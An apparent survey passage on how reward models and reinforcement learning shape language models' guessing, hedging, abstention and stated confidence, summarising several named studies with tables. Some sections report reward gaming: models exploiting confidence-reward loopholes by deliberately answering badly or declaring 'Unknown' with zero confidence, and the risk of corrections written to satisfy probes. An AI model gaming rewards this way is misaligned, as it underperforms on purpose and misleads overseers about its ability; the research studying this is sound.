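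The rate also can't show by itself whether a model guesses too much, because two models with the same attitude to risk can have very different rates. Suppose two models judge their chances perfectly and answer only when they are more than 75% likely to be right. One has a 90% chance on each of 100 questions. It answers them all and gets 10 wrong, so its guessing rate is 100%. The other has a 90% chance on 50 questions and a 10% chance on the other 50. It answers the first 50, gets 5 wrong and abstains on the rest, so its guessing rate is 5/55, or 9%.

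The prompt also affects how often a model guesses. In Kalai and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini had a guessing rate of 25% when the prompt gave no scoring rule and 98% when it was told to make its best guess. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. A low guessing rate can therefore reflect how a model interprets an ordinary question, and a single instruction can change that interpretation.

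Even so, the gap between 4% and 59% is wide enough that the models probably differ in how willing they are to guess. Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained on SimpleQA in February, but by October the two Gemini 4 models had the lowest guessing rates in the table. These results come from different tests, so they don't measure an improvement, but they do suggest that a company's models won't always have a high guessing rate just because an earlier one did.

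### Why nobody can trace these rates to a reward model

The published figures aren't enough to conclude that OpenAI's reward model penalises wrong answers too little and Google's penalises them more, because the companies don't disclose the full mix of data and rewards behind their released models.

Several stages of training could produce the same guessing rate. Demonstrations may have taught the model to answer questions beyond its knowledge, as Schulman argued. A reward model may have scored "I don't know" below a plausible wrong answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may have given abstentions and wrong answers the same score of zero. Developers may also have chosen the final version by its accuracy on benchmarks.

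A low guessing rate has just as many possible explanations. The company may have fixed its reward model, added demonstrations of "I don't know", penalized errors during reinforcement learning, or built in something like the consistency check. Instructions that the company adds to every conversation could also change the rate without further training.

Reward models can also change between releases, and a company may use several for different kinds of question. Even a leaked reward model would be only partial evidence, since tuning doesn't always pass a reward model's biases on to the policy. To find out how much a penalty matters, researchers have to train copies of one model that differ only in the reward. Outsiders can do that with open models but not with GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

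## Training trials and other repairs of the reward model

Leng and colleagues ran trials of this kind on two open models. They kept the same prompts and the learned reward model but altered how it treats stated confidence. The tuned policies became less overconfident, mainly because they stated lower numbers overall. Their stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right.

### Teaching the reward model about confidence

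One of their methods, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before tuning starts. It takes an ordinary preference pair and makes two copies of each answer, one ending in a high confidence score (a random number from 7 to 10) and one ending in a low score (0 to 3). The loss is

−log σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) ).

Each term is an ordinary ranking loss. If labellers chose "Canberra" and rejected "Sydney", the loss trains the reward model to score "Canberra, confidence 9" above "Canberra, confidence 2", and "Sydney, confidence 2" above "Sydney, confidence 9". The loss does not compare Canberra with Sydney, so Leng and colleagues apply it to a finished reward model that can already rank answers.

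Before retraining, one reward model tested on answers from RewardBench gave the high-confidence copy the higher score for 97% of the better answers and 94% of the worse ones. After retraining, it did so for 64% and 38%. Its accuracy at picking the better of two answers without confidence scores fell only from 83% to 82%.

Even a perfectly retrained reward model of this kind couldn't teach a policy to say 70% when its chance of being right is 70%. If the reward model gives an answer a 70% chance of being the chosen one, the loss is lowest when the high-confidence copy's reward is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, above the low-confidence copy's. At 30%, the low-confidence copy's reward is higher by the same amount. A policy therefore gets the most reward by stating high confidence when that chance is above 50% and low confidence when it is below 50%. The retraining data also treats confidence scores of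 7 and 10 alike and contains no scores from 4 to 6.

### Adjusting the reward during tuning

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training software calculates the reward. When the policy gives an answer with a confidence score, the software removes the score, has the reward model rate the answer by itself, and compares the rating with a running average of recent ratings. The final reward is

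rating + w × (rating − average) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and w is 2 in the main experiments. High confidence therefore increases the reward for an above-average answer and reduces it for a below-average one.

Suppose the running average is 1, a good answer gets a rating of 3 and a poor one gets −1. The policy's answer has a 70% chance of being good.

| Stated confidence | Reward if the answer is good | Reward if it is poor | Average reward |
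|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.80 |
| 70% | 3.8 | −1.8 | 2.12 |
| 100% | 5.0 | −3.0 | 2.60 |

The honest report of 70% earns less than a report of 100%. The reward is linear in s, so the best report is always 0% or 100%, as it was for Sahoo's absolute penalty. In this example, the policy earns the most by stating 100% when its chance of being correct is above 50% and 0% when it is below. By contrast, *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that a reward for correct answers combined with a bounded proper scoring rule produces calibrated confidence, though that reward needs an answer key.

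Subtracting a multiple of s² would move the best report away from the ends of the scale. But that report would then reflect how far the policy's expected rating exceeds the average, rather than the policy's chance of being right.

The running average is also a problem because it mixes scores from different questions. The ranking loss compares only answers to the same question, so a score of 3 on a mathematics problem may not be comparable to a 3 on a request for a poem. If the reward model rates all mathematics answers low, PPO-C rewards low confidence on mathematics even when the answers are right.

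### What the trained policies did

Leng and colleagues tuned Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts and added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn ones. Their closest control is a policy tuned on the same prompts with the ordinary reward. For Llama3-8B, reasoning step by step before answering, the results were:

| Test | Reward | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
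| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Ordinary | 0.255 | 0.504 | 74.3% |
| | PPO-M | 0.191 | 0.550 | 77.0% |
| | PPO-C | 0.155 | 0.558 | 76.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Ordinary | 0.265 | 0.562 | 71.9% |
| | PPO-M | 0.156 | 0.579 | 73.5% |
| | PPO-C | 0.117 | 0.605 | 71.9% |
| TruthfulQA | Ordinary | 0.554 | 0.592 | 40.8% |
| | PPO-M | 0.428 | 0.567 | 43.7% |
| | PPO-C | 0.329 | 0.519 | 46.8% |

Leng and colleagues highlight PPO-M's result on GSM8K, where ECE fell by 6.44 points and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The control's figures therefore imply that it stated almost 100% confidence on nearly every problem. The PPO-M policy stated about 96% on average and got 77% right. Of the 6.44-point drop in ECE, 2.73 points came from better accuracy and only 3.71 from lower confidence.

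Both methods had lower ECE than the control in all 24 comparisons (two models, six tests and two ways of prompting). AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved in 16 of the 24 comparisons for PPO-M and 19 for PPO-C. Compared with a policy tuned without any requests for confidence, PPO-M improved AUC in only 13 of 24. Most of the AUC results were below 0.6, and random confidence scores would give 0.5.

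This helps explain how PPO-C can improve ECE with a reward that favours extreme reports. The control policy's stated confidence was already at the high extreme, so almost any reduction in it lowered ECE. The reduction didn't have to depend on whether an answer was right, and seems to have depended very little on that. When Llama3-8B answered without reasoning first, PPO-C's policy got 10% of the GSM8K problems right and stated about 91% confidence on average. On CommonsenseQA, it got 77% right and stated at most 82%.

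Training also made only one pass through the prompts, so it probably ended well before the policy reached the reports that the reward favours. The penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of only 0.01 for Llama3-8B, which was probably too small to prevent extreme reports in a longer run. If so, more training would eventually push the reported numbers to 0 and 10, and ECE could rise again.

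Neither method reduced the policy's general ability much. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Llama3-8B got 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. A larger w improved PPO-C's calibration but slightly lowered its MT-Bench score. PPO-M was sensitive to how the reward model was retrained. When Leng and colleagues added the ordinary ranking loss, ECE on CommonsenseQA without reasoning was 0.229, no better than the control's 0.222.

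Adding the two confidence comparisons to DPO worked better. Compared with a control trained by ordinary DPO on the same pairs, ECE was lower in 22 of 24 cases and AUC was higher in 21. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K with reasoning, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.189 and AUC rose from 0.595 to 0.718, so the confidence scores were noticeably more informative.

One possible reason is that DPO trains the policy on low confidence scores that it would rarely produce by itself. Under PPO, a policy that nearly always states 10 has few chances to learn that a 3 would have received a higher reward. Goldberg raised the same concern about models that never produce "I don't know". With the DPO version, Mistral-7B's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, rose from 13.4 to 15.9, but Llama3-8B's fell from 15.9 to 14.7.

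### When the preferred answer is wrong

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C needs an answer key, because both use the labellers' preferences in place of correctness. If two answers both name Canberra and labellers prefer the better-written one, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour low confidence in the other, even though it is also correct.

Leng and colleagues saw this problem in mathematics data, where the chosen and rejected answers often reach the same result in different ways. They therefore kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality ratings. But four of their 12 source datasets, including the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, had no such ratings, so they sampled pairs from these at random.

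Filtering for clear gaps doesn't remove systematic labelling errors. Suppose fluent falsehoods win 60% of their comparisons because labellers miss the errors. PPO-M then trains the reward model to score the high-confidence copy of a fluent falsehood 0.41 above the low-confidence copy. PPO-C has the same weakness, because it rewards high confidence on any answer that the reward model rates above average. Either method could make a policy more confident in the errors that labellers most often miss.

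### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues' repair involves no retraining. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from them in a final step. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for their hedged answers and subtracted the average for the same answers stated plainly. The difference is a direction p that represents hedging. For each new answer, they then replaced the activations h with

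h − α (p · h) p,

where p · h measures how far the activations extend along the hedging direction and α sets how much of that to remove.

If a hedge moves an answer's activations two units along this direction, and each unit lowers the score by 1.5 points, the hedge lowers the score by 3 points. Setting α to 0.5 halves this penalty, and setting it to 1 removes the penalty entirely. Setting α to 1.5 overcorrects, so the hedge raises the score by 1.5 points.

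Hedging affected more than this one direction, and the traces that remained after the repair were useful. Without them, the repaired model would be indifferent to hedges, and a policy would still gain nothing from hedging. In all five models, the repaired version preferred plain wording on questions where the original had ranked the plain answers correctly, and preferred the hedge where the original had ranked them incorrectly.

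The repaired reward model therefore scores hedges based on what it has learned, but the policy should hedge based on what the policy itself has learned. A policy that has learned a fact missing from the reward model could lose reward for stating it plainly.

Fein and colleagues also removed the directions for the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high". They then measured the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness again:

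| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by nearly two-thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues expected such a loss in models whose preference for a label already reflected some real knowledge, because removing the direction removes that knowledge too. A developer would have to choose α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even the best α raised the correlation by only 0.003, within the margin of error.

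Removing the hedging direction didn't reduce general accuracy: the five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 both before and after. The change also carried over to more natural wording. Where the original and repaired models preferred different answers, GPT-5.1 judged that the repaired models' choices expressed more uncertainty. These choices were neither better nor worse on balance, since average accuracy stayed the same.

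Fein and colleagues didn't tune a policy on a repaired reward model, so nobody knows whether the repair would change a chatbot's behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that it would, because the reward model's strong bias against hedging didn't raise the policy's stated confidence. A policy might also learn confident wording that lies outside the removed direction.

On questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models still favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The same approach, removing a single direction, couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

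### Reward models that distrust unfamiliar claims

A biography or plot summary contains dozens of claims, so one confidence score for the whole answer is not very informative, and there is no answer key to check the answer against. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to give low scores to long answers on topics unfamiliar to the models, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

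The idea came from experiments on short questions. When a reward model can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, its score defaults to the typical score of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. Kang and colleagues trained some reward models on data where every unfamiliar answer was right, and others on data where every unfamiliar answer was wrong. On new unfamiliar questions, the first group gave high scores and the second gave low ones, whether or not the answers were correct.

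Long answers earned 2 points for each true fact and lost 3 for each false one. Leaving a fact out scores zero, so by the break-even rule a policy should include it only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Problems arise when the reward model has to estimate these points for claims it can't check. Suppose it learned from a stronger chatbot whose claims on obscure topics were 80% true. It would score each obscure claim at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point, and the policy would gain by inventing more of them. If only 30% of the obscure claims in its training data were true, it would score each at −1.5 points, and the policy would gain by leaving them out.

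To get a reward model of the more cautious kind, Kang and colleagues followed four steps:

1. Train a pretrained model to write biographies or plot summaries.
2. Have it write answers to many prompts.
3. Count the true and false facts in each answer with FActScore, an automatic fact-checker that looks up sources.
4. Train a reward model on these scores, starting from the same pretrained model.

The model that wrote the training answers then lacks the same facts as the reward model. Where those facts are missing, its answers were mostly made up, so the reward model learns to give low scores there. The comparison reward model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which had learned many facts that the pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, had not. This reward model greatly overestimated the scores on unfamiliar topics.

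| Task | True facts after imitation only | After PPO with the comparison reward model | After PPO with the cautious reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Kang and colleagues found that the PPO policy trained with the cautious reward model wrote about as many true facts as the other PPO policy, but far fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the imitation-trained model described a small yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy tuned with the cautious reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is wrong only about the short films.

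The experiment can't show that caution alone made the difference. The cautious reward model was trained on answers much like those it would later score, while the comparison model was trained on another chatbot's answers. That closer match could have improved its scores even without added caution. FActScore also supplied both the training scores and the final results, so any consistent errors it makes would count as improvements. Kang and colleagues tested only one small model on two narrow tasks.

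This method avoids Schulman's objection, without answering it, because it relies on fact-checking instead of rankings. It needs fewer checks than scoring every answer during tuning. But the reward model still can't detect individual errors, so its caution can apply only to whole areas of ignorance.

### Rewards from a model's internal signals

A language model may have information about a claim's truth that it doesn't put into words. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this information to train Google's Gemma-3-12B to correct its own long answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims in Gemma's answers with web search, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict those verdicts from Gemma's activations.

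One probe finds factual claims as Gemma generates text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy must keep, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. Two more probes then estimate whether the retraction or correction is good, and their estimates serve as the reward. These two probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which tuning can't alter. The full reward also depends on whether the text is readable and on topic.

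Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a policy might retract everything. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by adjusting the reward to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40. That ratio, rather than an estimate of the harm from errors, helps determine when the policy admits doubt.

The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only part of this came from a better policy:

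| Source of the reduction | Share of the original false claims removed |
|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer errors from the start | 10 points |
| Corrections placed in the text make the rest of the answer more careful | 35 points |
| Corrections and retractions resolve flagged errors | 13 points |

The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim. The untuned Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when the probes flagged its errors and its corrections went into the text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from running the probes while the chatbot is in use.

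The policy's 10-point improvement is still notable, because the reward applied only to corrections and retractions, not to the original answers. The policy made as many claims per answer as before, about 63, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's, and the largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Prasad and colleagues also tried choosing the best of 256 candidate corrections, using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The corrections chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Using the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for checking every correction with Gemini and web search.

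The probes still miss 44 of every 100 false claims. Of the 56 they flag, the policy corrects about 12, retracts about 20 and handles the remaining 24 badly. About 15% of flagged claims are true, so the system sometimes casts doubt on correct statements.

Gemini labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If it regularly marks certain false claims as true, the probes will learn to do the same, and the evaluation won't reveal the error. Prasad and colleagues checked many of its verdicts by hand to reduce this risk.

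The policy might also learn to write corrections that satisfy the probes without being true. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this over 360 training steps. They credit the frozen copy and the readability checks, but accept that longer training could change the result.

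## Training trials that put a price on wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards checks answers against a key, but its usual right-or-wrong reward gives a model no incentive to abstain. Several groups have changed the reward to penalize wrong answers. Their models make far fewer errors, but in most tests they also give fewer right answers.

### Fixed prices for right, wrong and declined

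Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They trained a separate copy of the model for each value of λ.

The first test used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to work out which of five to seven islanders were knights. With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), it answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With λ = 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves at most 3% wrong. Models trained with penalties from 1 to 5 abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, although the prompt didn't identify which were hard.

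The second test used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Penalty (λ) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one point. A penalty of 10 removed three-quarters of the errors but also more than a quarter of the right answers. Between 10% and 21% of the answers still marked wrong were correct and differed from the key only in notation.

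### Did abstention follow the break-even rule?

High accuracy among the answers given can't settle this, because a model that withheld too much would also have high accuracy. It is more informative to look at the answers that disappear when the penalty rises. Raising λ from 5 to 10 moves the break-even probability from 83% to 91%, so the extra abstentions should replace answers whose chance of being right was between 83% and 91%. The MATH results imply the following:

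| Change in penalty | Change in break-even probability | Right answers lost (points) | Wrong answers avoided (points) | Share of withheld answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0% to 50% | 0.9 | 5.2 | 14% |
| 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 2 to 5 | 67% to 83% | 4.0 | 0.8 | 83% |
| 5 to 10 | 83% to 91% | 19.0 | 2.5 | 88% |

Three of the four shares are close to what the rule predicts. The exception, from 1 to 2, involves only 2% of the problems. The match is rough because these are net differences between separately trained models, but it is better than the I-don't-know rates alone would suggest.

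When the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 points, the model trained with that penalty averaged 0.39 points per problem, and the next best averaged 0.28. When the penalty was 2 or 5 points, the model trained with the next lower penalty did slightly better than the one trained with the matching penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues chose which stage of each training run to keep by its score on these same problems, so all the results may be slightly inflated.

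Individual puzzles fit the rule less well. Mohamadi and colleagues describe two that the λ = 0 model solved on every attempt and the λ = 10 model declined about 70% of the time. They also read 44 abstentions and found that in 59% the stated reason was time or effort, for example "This is taking too long". The puzzle responses had a length limit, and the penalty for exceeding it was half that for a wrong answer. Some abstentions may therefore be due more to the length of the working than to doubt about the result.

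Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train a single model to adjust to a stated penalty, by putting a random λ in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with λ fixed at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. If a policy ignores the stated penalty, its expected reward depends only on the average, and training seems to have settled close to such a policy. Wu and colleagues got a similar result with random thresholds.

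Mohamadi and colleagues combined the separate models by giving each MATH problem to the λ = 10 model first and passing it to a less cautious one after each abstention, stopping at λ = 1. This method got 88.5% of the problems right, the same as the λ = 0 model, and 6.9% wrong, compared with 11.4% for the λ = 0 model. It needed about 1.5 model calls per problem.

### The same reward on factual questions

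Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, kept the penalty at 1 and moved to factual questions, where the model may simply not have the answer. They trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a question set called CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they also trained models with RLHF and with a right-or-wrong reward that charged the same for an abstention as for an error. Llama's averages over the four sets were:

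| Training | From memory: right | Wrong | Abstained | With retrieved documents: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and eliminated abstention. When the model answered from memory, switching to the three-way reward reduced right answers by 5.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 42.8. About 12% of the withheld answers would have been right, far below the 50% above which answering earns more reward on average than abstaining.

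The rule worked less well on questions outside the training set. On MuSiQue, where each question combines several facts, both models scored below zero with and without documents, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Llama answering from memory got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong. It had learned to abstain much more often, but not often enough for questions this hard.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the break-even probability. For Llama on CRAG with documents:

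| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 cut right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6. About 63% of the withheld answers were right, within the 50–75% range that the rule predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge this with a score that gives abstentions 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the +0.5 model scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

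### Abstaining on everything, or never trying it

With λ = 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which earns 0 points. This was not the best policy for that penalty, since the λ = 10 model would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle with 20 points deducted for each error.

The collapse probably happened in stages. Early in training, the model often made mistakes, which lost it 20 points each, or ran out of space, which lost it 10. Even a model that finished every puzzle and got 90% right would have lost 1.1 points on average, so "I don't know" usually scored higher than an attempt and became more common on easy and hard puzzles alike. Once every sampled response is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward, so the model gets no signal to start answering again, even though it could now solve the easy puzzles. The λ = 10 model came close to this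 point, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but only about 10% by step 300.

A policy that hardly ever abstains has the opposite problem. These trials use GRPO or close variants, which sample several responses to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If none of the responses is an abstention, the comparison can't show whether abstaining would have been better.

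Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show that the size of the penalty can then have no effect on training. Under their scoring rule, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, so answering breaks even with abstaining when the probability of being right is t. If the model samples eight answers, two right and six wrong, the group averages −0.40 at t = 65% and −0.60 at t = 85%. In both cases a right answer is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the training signal is the same.

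In this October 2026 study, Terven and colleagues compared two ways of teaching Qwen3-14B when to answer. One was reinforcement learning, in four variants with three runs each. The other left the model alone and trained a second copy, the selector, to predict whether a proposed answer was right. The system then showed an answer only if the selector's estimate was above t. They trained on TriviaQA and tested thresholds of 65% and 85% on new TriviaQA questions and on another set, NQ-Open:

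| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Average score, TriviaQA | Average score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Untrained model's own confidence as a filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
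| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more careful than the prompt alone did, but worked no better than a simple filter. The training variants differed in how many responses they compared and whether the penalty matched the stated threshold. Results varied so much between repeated runs that Terven and colleagues couldn't tell whether any of these choices helped. Each run used only 504 questions, so these results are weak evidence against those of larger trials such as TruthRL.

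The selector clearly helped on TriviaQA but failed on NQ-Open, where no method beat always abstaining. At the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers it released on NQ-Open were wrong, although the rule allows at most 15%. The selector had learned to convert its scores into probabilities on TriviaQA, and that conversion didn't transfer to NQ-Open.

The answer key led to marking errors here too. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 responses that the automatic marking had counted as wrong and judged 40 of them correct. They chose the sample for variety, so this isn't the overall error rate. Correcting the labels barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA. But marking that rejects correct answers makes abstaining look better than it is, and a model trained on it will learn to withhold some of those answers.

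### Paying for an honest number

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a point for each right answer and subtracted a Brier penalty, the squared error of its stated confidence. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with a set of paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so there was often good reason for low confidence.

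| Test | Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six new tasks | None (starting model) | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Right or wrong only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, calibration was close to perfect and accuracy barely fell. AUC also rose, so the model hadn't just lowered its stated confidence on every answer. On new tasks, the ECE was 0.21, half the starting model's, but stated confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average. Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other tasks.

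Damani and colleagues also used the training prompt to tell the model to discuss its uncertainty before giving a number, but this instruction explains little of the gain. When they gave the same instruction to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, that model's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Which confidence rewards can a model game?

Doubling the Brier penalty makes deliberate errors pay when the chance of being right is below 50%, and a logarithmic penalty of ordinary weight does so below about 65%. Tan and colleagues tested whether models find these loopholes. For Qwen2.5-3B, trained and tested on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, accuracy was:

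| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Plus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Plus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Plus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The double penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as you would expect if the model gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to roughly zero. On another mathematics set, BigMath, the double penalty had almost no effect, even though the model could solve at most a third of the hard problems and would have earned a higher reward by gaming the formula. A loophole in the formula is therefore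 a risk, but Tan and colleagues can't yet predict when a model will use it.

Among rewards without a loophole, some tolerate overconfidence better than others. They all pay most for the honest number, but training never reaches the exact optimum, so the cost of a near miss matters. Suppose the true chance of being right is 70%:

| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
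| Right or wrong only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The hybrid gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1. In Tan and colleagues' trials on three small models, stated confidence mostly changed as the table suggests. Models trained only on right or wrong were the most overconfident, and those trained with rewards close to the hybrid were the least. A developer worried about confident errors could choose the hybrid, but training with it gave 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for the right-or-wrong reward, even though in theory the hybrid gives the model no reason to answer badly.

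### An average that is right and reports that say little

Wang, Luo and colleagues found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) that confidence training can lower ECE without making individual confidence reports more informative. Before this training, the three models they examined almost always stated one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier-penalty reward, ECE fell but AUC didn't improve, and the confidence values stayed bunched together. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

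The cause is again a shortage of samples. The training signal for any confidence value is proportional to how often the model reports that value. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right, and it reports "90%" in 99 of 100 attempts and "50%" in the other one. The average Brier penalty is 0.41 for reporting "90%" and 0.25 for reporting "50%", so the honest report is better. But the training signal towards it is only 0.01 × 0.158 ≈ 0.0016, where 0.01 is how often the model reports "50%" and 0.158 is how far that report's penalty falls below the model's average. If the model reported each number half the time, the signal would be 0.04, or 25 times as strong.

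Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore add an imitation stage before reinforcement learning to get the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses to each question and score each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then replace the confidence stated in each response with the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a confidence of 70% and its wrong ones 20%, so the average confidence is still 40%. They train the model on equal numbers of responses at each confidence level, and it imitates the reasoning only in the right ones.

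| Training of Qwen3-8B | Eight mathematics tests: ECE | AUC | Eight general tests: ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Brier-penalty reward | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Imitation stage, then the same reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The extra stage helped with all five confidence rewards tested. The middle row also makes the paper's diagnosis look somewhat too pessimistic, since AUC on these tests was higher after ordinary confidence training than before it. The reports did become more informative, but much less than the fall in ECE would lead one to expect.

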